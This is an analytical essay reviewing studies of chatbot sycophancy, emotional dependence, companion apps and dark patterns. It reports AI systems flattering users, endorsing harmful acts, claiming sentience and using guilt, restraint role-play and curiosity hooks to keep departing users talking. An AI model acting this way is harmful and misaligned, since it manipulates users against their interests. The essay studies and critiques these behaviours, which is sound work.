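Restoring the old version removed the worst flattery, but ordinary models were already very agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, before the flattering update.

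They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. In another test, the models endorsed 47 percent of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

The figures for general advice and harmful acts need some care because Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For general advice, this left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model. The Reddit test included only people whom the forum had blamed, so a model that answered at random would have scored about 50 percent. The test shows that models often excuse people whom other humans blame, but not whether this is flattery or poor judgement.

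In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they ran the tests between March and August 2025 and included GPT-5 among the models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026, which companies have trained since the GPT-4o episode made the problem widely known.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

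People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions, though nobody checked whether they did.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. Their judgements of who was right changed with whether the reply took their side. A warm, chatty style had no effect on those judgements, and neither did being told that the reply came from an AI. Making a chatbot sound more formal would therefore not solve the problem.

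Participants also had trouble noticing this kind of influence. They called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Outside the laboratory, some users do notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery in about 9 percent of the user discussions it examined, while other users valued the validation.

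The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral chatbot, so some of the 13 percent may reflect people's dislike of being told off by a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with an impartial one that set out several points of view, and in some studies also with one that challenged the user.

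In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeing chatbot became nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, but they spent just as much time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure only as exploratory.

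In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with an agreeing chatbot were no more inclined to blame the other person in a quarrel than those who talked to a neutral one, and no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues may therefore have found some of the harm only because they compared flattery with criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) chose the agreeing chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

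### Month-long trials of chatbot use

In the best-known trial of whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

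On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to chatbot use. Holidays or the season could have caused them.

The most often repeated result is that participants who chatted for longer each day finished lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But participants chose the extra time themselves, and someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer. So although the correlation comes from a trial, it doesn't show that the chatting caused the loneliness.

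The random assignments gave less alarming results. People assigned either voice scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those assigned text, and personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than a free choice of topic. These comparisons are not perfect, because they adjust for time spent, which the type of chatbot affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

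Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested friendliness more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

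The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4. Users did not find them any more helpful. Yet people who used the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. They found no benefit to psychological or social health from the four weeks of use.

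The comparison with addiction may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when a routine ends. Liking and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth rather than in the most intense version. Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 at roughly that moderate level. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

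### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Some evidence also favours companion apps. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues reported in 2025 that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In an earlier survey of about a thousand students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey can't prove the app did so, but it would be wrong to dismiss the possibility.

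The relief may not last. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a later paper by De Freitas, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit or harm, and a few people can be strongly affected even when the average effect is negligible.

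*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with people. The study was not a trial, so it may be that unhappy people with few friends simply have more reason to keep using the app. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, although the researchers used a statistical correction for the dropouts.

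So an AI companion can probably comfort a lonely person for an evening, but the longer trials have not shown that it makes people less lonely, or that it makes most people lonelier.

### Reliance and dependence

Relying on a chatbot is often sensible. A man who writes poor English may use one for every letter to his landlord and get better letters as a result. He would defend the habit if asked, and if the service closed he would be annoyed and find another. Reliance becomes harmful dependence when a person keeps going back although it does him little good, can't comfortably stop, or gives up other help that he needs. The hours a person spends with a chatbot are therefore weak evidence of harmful dependence unless one also knows what he gets from them and what they replace.

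Attachment can be healthy too. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's distinction between secure attachment, in which reliable support helps a person to cope, and dysfunctional attachment, which causes anxiety. A companion may become a source of anxiety if an update abruptly changes its character, for instance. (Some companion apps also play on users' guilt when they say goodbye.)

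The main developers say they don't want to encourage dependence. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and since October 2025 it has also told models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that it had not yet built its research on emotional reliance into its pre-release checks, and in October it said it would add tests for this. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says the model should not flatter users or try to make them rely on it against their real interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which would cover the man with the letters.

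These policies set a reasonable standard, but they are not evidence of how a model behaves. Companies also have reasons to make their products more personal, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the April episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That promise addresses the cause more directly than a rule against flattery, because it concerns what the training rewards.

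### When nobody intended the effect

OpenAI wanted a model that people liked, but it used a measure of liking that also rewarded flattery. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted the model to encourage people to act on their anger. Similarly, Tracy's cruise director counted comments, and his deputy worked out that cartwheels would get him mentioned, though the director hadn't ordered them. The deputy knew what he was doing, whereas a model can become more flattering in training without anyone, including the model, having planned it.

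Someone who decides not to apologise to his sister because a chatbot took his side is in the same position whether an executive planned the flattery or a training process produced it. Intent does matter for blame, because calling something manipulation usually implies that someone exploited a weakness on purpose. A company that honestly failed to foresee the result has been careless at most.

That excuse weakens once the company knows of the risk. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and some of its testers had sensed something was wrong. Since OpenAI published its account, every developer has been able to read how thumbs-up ratings can favour flattery. A company that now trains on such ratings without testing for flattery is choosing to take the risk. If it finds the effect and keeps it because people return more often, it is steering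 them deliberately.

A majority in Ibrahim and colleagues' test preferred the agreeing chatbot even after trying the others, so a developer could reply that it is only giving people what they choose. This is a fair argument against banning agreeable chatbots. But those people chose after short conversations, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial most of the extra appeal of a warm chatbot disappeared within a month. First impressions are therefore a poor measure of what users want. A company could learn more by asking the same people again after a few weeks, and could give those later answers more weight when it trains its next model.

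## Leaving: what delays a person who wants to stop

A casino or chatbot operator that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to delay their departure. This section covers the short delay between wanting to stop for now and stopping. Leaving a service for good involves other obstacles, such as the memory a chatbot has stored or the steps needed to cancel a subscription.

### Locked doors and sailing times

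However much a patient in Goffman's hospital wanted to leave, he had to stay until the staff, who had the keys, decided he was fit to go. He knew the doors were locked to keep him in.

A ship's timetable only postpones leaving. A passenger who has had enough on the second day at sea must wait for the next port and pay for her own flight home. The timetable also shortens her visits ashore, since she has to be back on board by the sailing time even if she would rather have dinner in town. But the cruise line published the timetable before she paid, and a ship at sea could hardly let people off on request.

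A casino visitor can walk out whenever she likes, so anything that delays her has to work on her attention or mood. This makes the casino the closest comparison for a chatbot, whose user can close the window at any time.

### Slot machines without a stopping point

The best-known study of how casinos prolong play is *Addiction by Design* (2012), by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who spent years in Las Vegas interviewing gamblers and slot machine designers. Many heavy gamblers told her they played to stay in "the zone", a state in which they stopped thinking about time, money and other people, rather than to win. They valued winning mainly because it paid for more play.

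Schüll shows how the machines' design suits this wish. On an old machine, the gambler put in a coin, pulled a lever, waited for the reels and scooped up any winnings, and each pause was a chance to stop. A modern machine takes banknotes, turns them into credits, adds any winnings to the balance and starts the next game at the touch of a button. Frequent small payouts, often smaller than the bet, make the balance fall more slowly. The gambler can stand up at any time, but nothing in the game prompts her to. Some gamblers trust themselves so little to stop that they ask casinos to bar them.

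Schüll found many of her interviewees through recovery groups, so her account describes people with serious gambling problems better than it describes casual gamblers. She also didn't compare otherwise identical machines with and without a given feature. Still, the effects the designers told her they were aiming for closely match what the gamblers told her they felt.

Anyone can estimate the cost of staying longer at a slot machine. A gambler who bets a dollar every five seconds on a machine that keeps an average of 5 percent of each bet loses about 60 cents a minute, or 36 dollars an hour.

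### The missing clocks and windows

A more familiar story is that casinos have no clocks or windows because their owners want gamblers to lose track of time. Snopes looked into the claim about clocks and could not find a definitive answer. IFLScience notes that casinos do put clocks in sports betting areas, because those bets depend on when a match starts. It also reports casino insiders' explanation that Nevada's casinos had clocks on the walls when gambling became legal in 1931, but took them down because gamblers complained about seeing the time. This explanation is convenient for the industry, but if it is true, those gamblers wanted to forget the time, much like the people Schüll interviewed.

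Bill Friedman, who advocates maze-like casinos, has called the story about clocks a "myth", according to Mental Floss' *Why Don't Casinos Have Windows?*. His book of more than 600 pages doesn't explicitly recommend blocking windows to confuse gamblers about the time, although big windows would conflict with his aim of keeping their attention on the machines. The casino's side told Time Out that sunlight causes glare on cards and screens, and that everyone carries a phone or a watch. Mark Griffiths, a psychologist who studies gambling, reviewed more than 15 studies of casino design and found no conclusive research on the effect of windows or wall clocks, Time Out also reports.

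Many casinos lack clocks and windows, but nobody has shown that this keeps people playing. Macau announced in 2021 that electronic gaming tables would need clocks, as a responsible gambling measure. The authorities hoped clocks would help, but their decision isn't evidence that clocks do. The pace of the game probably matters more, because players with phones will only check the time if they think of it.

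### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A slot machine cannot detect that a gambler has decided to go home, but people often tell a chatbot that they are leaving. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users in conversations on three companion apps said goodbye before they left, more often after a long conversation. It is rude to leave another person without a word, and some people evidently keep the habit of saying goodbye when they use software. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) calls the moment of exit "commercially exploitable", because the company can still respond before the user has gone.

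To find out what companies do with that moment, the researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps. The AI model GPT-4o played the user for four short exchanges, and then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The study's summary calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but no real person was leaving. Two coders read each reply and looked for six tactics:

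- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something she will miss if she goes
- implying that her departure hurts the chatbot
- pressing her with questions
- ignoring the goodbye
- acting as if she could not leave without permission, for instance by describing the character grabbing her arm

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, used none in 200 replies.

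The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent, which Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports as "more than 37 percent". Including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent. The first version of the study gave 43 percent, and the phrase "nearly half" remains in the later version's closing discussion, apparently left over from the earlier count. The reason for the revision is unclear, but 37.4 percent matches the later version's counts for each app.

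The figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. But a friend who says "Going already?" at the end of dinner usually means it as a compliment. Excluding that category would lower the average to roughly a quarter. That would still leave many replies that used guilt, pressure or descriptions of grabbing the user's arm after a four-message chat.

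Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid such replies, but not that the other five companies asked for them. A model that has learned from human dialogue and fiction may become clingy without instructions, especially when it plays a possessive boyfriend. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some may have had such roles. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the replies come from the companies' instructions, training that rewards longer use, or neither.

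### What kept people talking

Three experiments then tested such replies on American adults. The study's summary reports 3,300 nationally representative participants, but the final samples total 3,458, and the first sample wasn't described as representative.

In that first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. A message then told them the required time was over and asked them to choose one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, but people could stay for up to ten more minutes.

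The table shows averages. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which people read such an exchange and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to give up the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would give up the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
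| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains that it "didn't even get an answer" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most quoted result, that messages after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times, comes from the hint. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone answered the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

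Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and amused they had felt just after Jessie's reply. A mediation analysis estimated how much of the reply's effect passed through each feeling. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This fits people telling Jessie off in short bursts. Guilt and amusement did not help explain any of these effects.

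The analysis is weaker because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings. Someone who has just stayed for two minutes may conclude that she must have been curious. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence because it compares the feelings directly. Hinting that there was one more thing to learn raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment practically unchanged. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so its effect does not depend on a relationship with the chatbot.

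Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, so some of what the researchers counted as engagement was a second attempt to say goodbye. 43 percent answered politely. One person told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Another, after Jessie had grabbed their arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

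Two features of the design may have inflated the effects. The software told participants to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave, and a person with a bus to catch would probably be harder to delay. The neutral farewell also gave them nothing to answer. A friendly question about their evening plans might have kept them almost as long, but the experiment didn't include one.

### What the tactics cost the company

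In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from an invented company and read one of the replies. Those who read the arm-grabbing reply or the plea not to leave were much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. Outside the experiments, a participant posted Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where other users called it "clingy" and compared it to toxic relationships.

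The hint did the company no measurable harm on any of these scales, although it kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so many had reached the second level of notice and knew what it was for, but they didn't mind enough to leave. They were stating intentions about a fictional company, but their answers suggest that customers will punish a company for needy replies and tolerate teasing ones. A company that tests its replies only against complaints and cancellations would therefore end up using the hint.

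### Closing questions in general assistants

In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant and told ChatGPT users to expect fewer endings such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…". This is according to the summary of its release notes in Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. People on Reddit had complained that these endings felt like clickbait, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. The teasers rely on curiosity, as Jessie's hint does, but they can come at the end of any answer, just when the user has what he came for, and not only after a goodbye.

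In *New Paper on ChatGPT's "Praise/Prompt Envelope" and How It Keeps You Talking*, Grosser describes a wider pattern in which ChatGPT affirms the user and then nudges them to continue. He and his co-author, Søren Pold, identified it through a critical reading of the interface. They describe the pattern well, and many users will recognise it, but they don't measure how much longer anyone stays.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, gave 26 models 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, whereas earlier tests had mostly used invented ones. An AI judge checked the replies for nine kinds of violation, including the engagement hook, which is any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. The lowest overall violation rate fell from 27.2 percent for a model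 released in April 2026 to 13.8 percent for one released in September.

That overall rate mostly concerns other behaviour, such as flattery and failing to admit to being an AI. For hooks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 violated the rule in about 36 percent of the checks. But the test includes only checks where an earlier model had misbehaved, so 36 percent isn't the share of ordinary answers that contain a hook. Huang and colleagues also sent the messages to the models directly, without the instructions that a company adds in its app. The result shows that hooks also occur outside companion apps, but not how often a ChatGPT or Claude user meets one.

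Counting the questions at the end of a chatbot's replies would be a poor way to measure whether it delays people who want to stop, because some of those questions help the user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.AI respond to vulnerable people. It connects follow-up questions with thinking a problem through instead of brooding on it, and treats a decline in them as a failing. GPT-4.1 asked fewer of them over four weeks. In exploratory comparisons, it also probed less with users who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness.

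A follow-up question from an assistant is useful if the answer would change the advice. Suppose a man asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The advice depends on what other medicines he takes, so the assistant has good reason to ask about them. But if it offers to reveal the one painkiller mistake nearly everyone makes, either its answer left out something important or the offer is meant to keep him in the conversation.

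Break reminders are meant to help people stop, and some laws now require them. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025 for long sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which clearly means yes. Users can close the window, but OpenAI could easily have added a button that ended the session. The announcement contains no figures on how many people take the break.

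In the same post, OpenAI says its goal is to help people finish what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The return rate is a better measure than minutes spent, but people also return out of habit and attachment, so the return rate alone doesn't show whether an assistant is useful or hard to stay away from.

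### What an extra minute shows

The experiments with Jessie assigned replies at random, so they show that the replies influenced people, but not that they did harm. A single delay of 82 seconds is trivial, and the person loses no money, unlike the gambler at the slot machine. If the hint worked every evening, it would take up a little over eight hours a year. But nobody has tested it on the same people for even a week, and a user who has heard "one more thing" ten times may well stop responding to it.

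*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom had exchanged very large numbers of messages with them. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. But a user who has fallen in love with a chatbot will both hear more romance from it and stay longer, so these records don't establish that the romance kept him there.

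To show harm, a study would have to measure what the extra time replaced. A trial could give one group a companion that says goodnight and another one that hints at a reason to stay, then compare how much people slept, how often they saw friends and whether they wished they had stopped earlier. The same delay matters more for a child with school in the morning than for a retired man with a free afternoon.

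A tactic can be wrong even if the user loses only a minute. If Jessie has one more thing to say only because the user is leaving, the hint is a trick. Many people would object once they understood it, so for them it fails the test of endorsement. The extra minute is then a fair measure of how well the trick worked, and a company that reports it as engagement is counting time from people who had already said they wanted to leave.

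## Disclosure: whether telling people about the steering protects them

For defaults, experiments have mostly contradicted the assumption that people who know about steering will resist it. That assumption makes explanation the obvious remedy for a trick people would object to if they understood it. Before it was tested, it also led some people to expect that explanation would spoil useful nudges along with harmful ones. In 2011 a House of Lords committee preferred open disclosure on ethical grounds but accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because telling everyone might make them less effective. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), quote the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

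### Four things a company can disclose

Suppose a woman asks a shopping chatbot for a tent. The company could tell her four different things about the conversation, and each would make her aware of the steering to a different degree.

| What the company discloses | What she can now notice | What she may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| She is talking to an AI. | One feature of the setting, which is the first level | Whether anyone is steering her |
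| The tent is sponsored. | The first level and a hint of the second, since somebody paid | How the payment affected what the chatbot wrote |
| The company put the tent in her basket by default so that more people would buy it. | The purpose of the default, which is the second level | Whether it worked on her |
| The company earns a commission if she buys it. | The motive for steering, which is part of the second level | Which parts of the conversation serve that motive |

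None of these disclosures takes her to the third level, where she would know the effect on herself. The company doesn't know it either. It could find out by experiment how many customers a default sways, but not whether she is one of them.

### Defaults that people know about

Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a practice version of an advance directive, a form on which someone records the medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027. They were mostly well educated and about 50 years old on average. Some forms had the answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others had the answers favouring a longer life already ticked. Half the participants learned about the ticks before they began and half only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked in advance.

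The form asked about five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Among people who did not yet know about the pre-ticked answers, 46.9 percent of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 percent when a longer life was the default, a gap of about 17 points. Among people who knew beforehand, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 percent, a gap of about 10 points.

Loewenstein and colleagues take this as good news for policymakers, who can be open about a default and still benefit from it. But the gap was over 40 percent smaller with the warning, so the warning may have given people some protection. The warning also told people that other participants had received the opposite ticks at random, so nobody could sensibly read the ticks as a doctor's recommendation. The ticks still had an effect, even without this usual reason for keeping a default.

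The defaults had no effect on how people answered a broader question about the overall goal of care. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever answer was already ticked, presumably because they already knew what they wanted.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), found that disclosure gave people no protection. In one of their seven experiments, research assistants offered free hot chocolate to about 200 people on a university campus. For some people, the sign said the drink came with whipped cream unless they asked otherwise. For others, it said the drink came without. Sometimes a second sign explained what the default was for. With that explanation, 90 percent of people took cream when it was the default and 2 percent when it wasn't. Without the explanation, the figures were 100 and 6 percent.

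Another experiment tested whether people resist a default more when it serves somebody else. The 817 participants imagined renting a flat with 14 optional energy-saving features. The landlord said he wanted either to help the environment or to get a tax break. On average, participants took 11.2 features when the rent included them by default and 5.5 when they had to add them. The default worked just as well when the landlord explained its influence before they chose as when he explained it afterwards, even when he wanted the tax break.

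People did think him more ethical if he explained first, rating him 4.98 out of 7 against 4.42, and they were more willing to deal with him again. A company could therefore improve its reputation through disclosure and lose hardly any sales. In a similar experiment, people took fewer luxury features once they knew what the landlord wanted, but the drop was the same whether or not the features were the default. They evidently corrected for his wishes but not for the influence of the default.

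An experiment with real money suggests the wording of a disclosure may matter. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam ten euros each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund. Most saw a button for a default gift of eight euros, some with an explanation and some without.

| What the students saw | Average gift (euros) | Gave exactly eight euros |
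|---|---|---|
| No default | 1.67 | 0% |
| Default alone | 3.24 | 20% |
| Default, with a note that it might influence them | 2.49 | 7% |
| Default, with a note that it was there to encourage higher gifts | 2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both notes | 2.85 | 17% |

Gifts did not differ clearly among the four groups with a default, and Bruns and colleagues conclude that defaults can be both open and effective. But each group had only about 40 students, too few to rule out that the notes substantially weakened the default. The note about influence roughly halved the default's effect on the average gift, and the group that read it didn't clearly give more than the students with no default. Students may have resisted more when the note was about influence on them than when it mentioned a good cause, though chance could also explain the difference.

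In most later experiments, disclosing a default did not weaken it. Michaelsen (2024) reviewed these experiments in *Transparency and nudging* and found only one with real stakes in which disclosure weakened the default. In that experiment, disclosure reduced the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent.

Disclosure may even strengthen a nudge. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that, on average, nudges changed behaviour more when a message disclosed them. *Transparent by choice* reports the same for online defaults when whoever set the default volunteers the information. People may cooperate more with someone who has been frank with them. But the advantage disappeared when the 2025 analysis was limited to the few studies that included a group without any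 nudge. Also, 88 percent of the pooled results concern defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so they are little help in predicting how passengers would behave if a cruise line explained why it routes them past the bar on the way to dinner.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosing a default doesn't change it, but an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest can change his advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The students saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more when the student's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

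Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an interest in high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when the estimators knew. Estimators who knew took about $6 off the advice, while those who didn't took off a little over $3. The extra discount was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so the estimators who knew did worse.

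Two things probably made the advisers push harder. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice may exaggerate to make up for it. He may also feel that he has done his duty by giving a warning, and that the client is now responsible for what she believes. The client doesn't know how much to discount the advice. Steffel and colleagues, citing later work by Cain and his co-authors, point out that people who read such a disclosure may have nothing to compare it with.

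Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. Suppose a guide on a cruise ship recommends a jeweller in the next port and mentions that she earns a commission there. A passenger who then goes elsewhere seems to be calling her dishonest, and knows she will lose the commission. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could trust advice less after such a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

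A chatbot user usually decides in private, which should reduce the pressure to comply. Still, some people answered politely when the companion chatbot Jessie begged them to stay, so software may create a little of the same pressure. A chatbot earns no commission, but the company that writes its instructions may reason like the advisers in the coin experiment. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels barely reduced persuasion.

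### AI labels and reminders

Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In a 2025 experiment led by Isabel Gallegos, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100 on average, with no clear difference between the groups, although more than nine in ten people believed the label they saw. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in their experiments on flattery, which also varied what people were told about the source of a reply.

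This isn't necessarily irrational, because a sound argument is just as sound when a machine writes it. An AI label mainly protects people who would otherwise mistake the speaker for a human, for example on the telephone. It does little for someone who knowingly opened a chatbot and wants to know whether its advice serves somebody else.

Some laws now require companion apps to remind users that the companion is not human, but most users chose the app knowing that it was software. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued in an opinion article that these reminders could make things worse. People may confide in a chatbot because it is not human, so a reminder might encourage them to say more. Being reminded that only a machine is listening might also make a lonely person feel lonelier. Both effects are plausible, but the article reports no trial of reminders. Reminders could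 still help a child, or a user who has begun to believe that the character is conscious. A trial would have to look at these groups separately, because an average could hide a benefit to one and harm to another.

### Recognising dark patterns in a chat

Users would need less disclosure if they could recognise steering for themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. They showed each person eleven short scenarios, each with two replies to the same message, and asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. They didn't tell participants that only one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern.

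The 34 participants noticed an average of about 7.5 of the eleven patterns. Of these participants, 31 objected to a sexual role-play, 31 to unrequested product recommendations and 29 to a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed needless length, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. These two patterns are close to ordinary chatbot behaviour, and several participants read them as politeness. In one scenario the chatbot praised a user for giving up his medication, and a participant called the reply "heart-warming".

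Many of those who recognised a pattern had come across it before. One woman distrusted a list of academic references because ChatGPT had given her false ones. But people who rated their own understanding of AI highly did not consistently recognise more patterns.

Most participants resisted what they saw as manipulation, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. This is some evidence that people can know they are being steered and not mind. However, the participants were reacting to a written example, not to a chatbot they had come to rely on.

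The interviews probably overstate how much people notice in daily life. The researchers had asked participants to look for manipulation, and participants compared the manipulative reply with a neutral one. In the book experiment, nobody gave shoppers such a hint while they chose, and most of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported no steering afterwards.

### Warnings during the conversation

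A separate program can give the hint during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects a dark pattern. They randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Each participant used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern at ten set points, and after each one the participant had to make a decision. For instance, the chatbot described one hotel as a charming find and gave the other a single plain sentence, although the first had worse ratings and cost more.

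| Group | Steered decisions that went the chatbot's way |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
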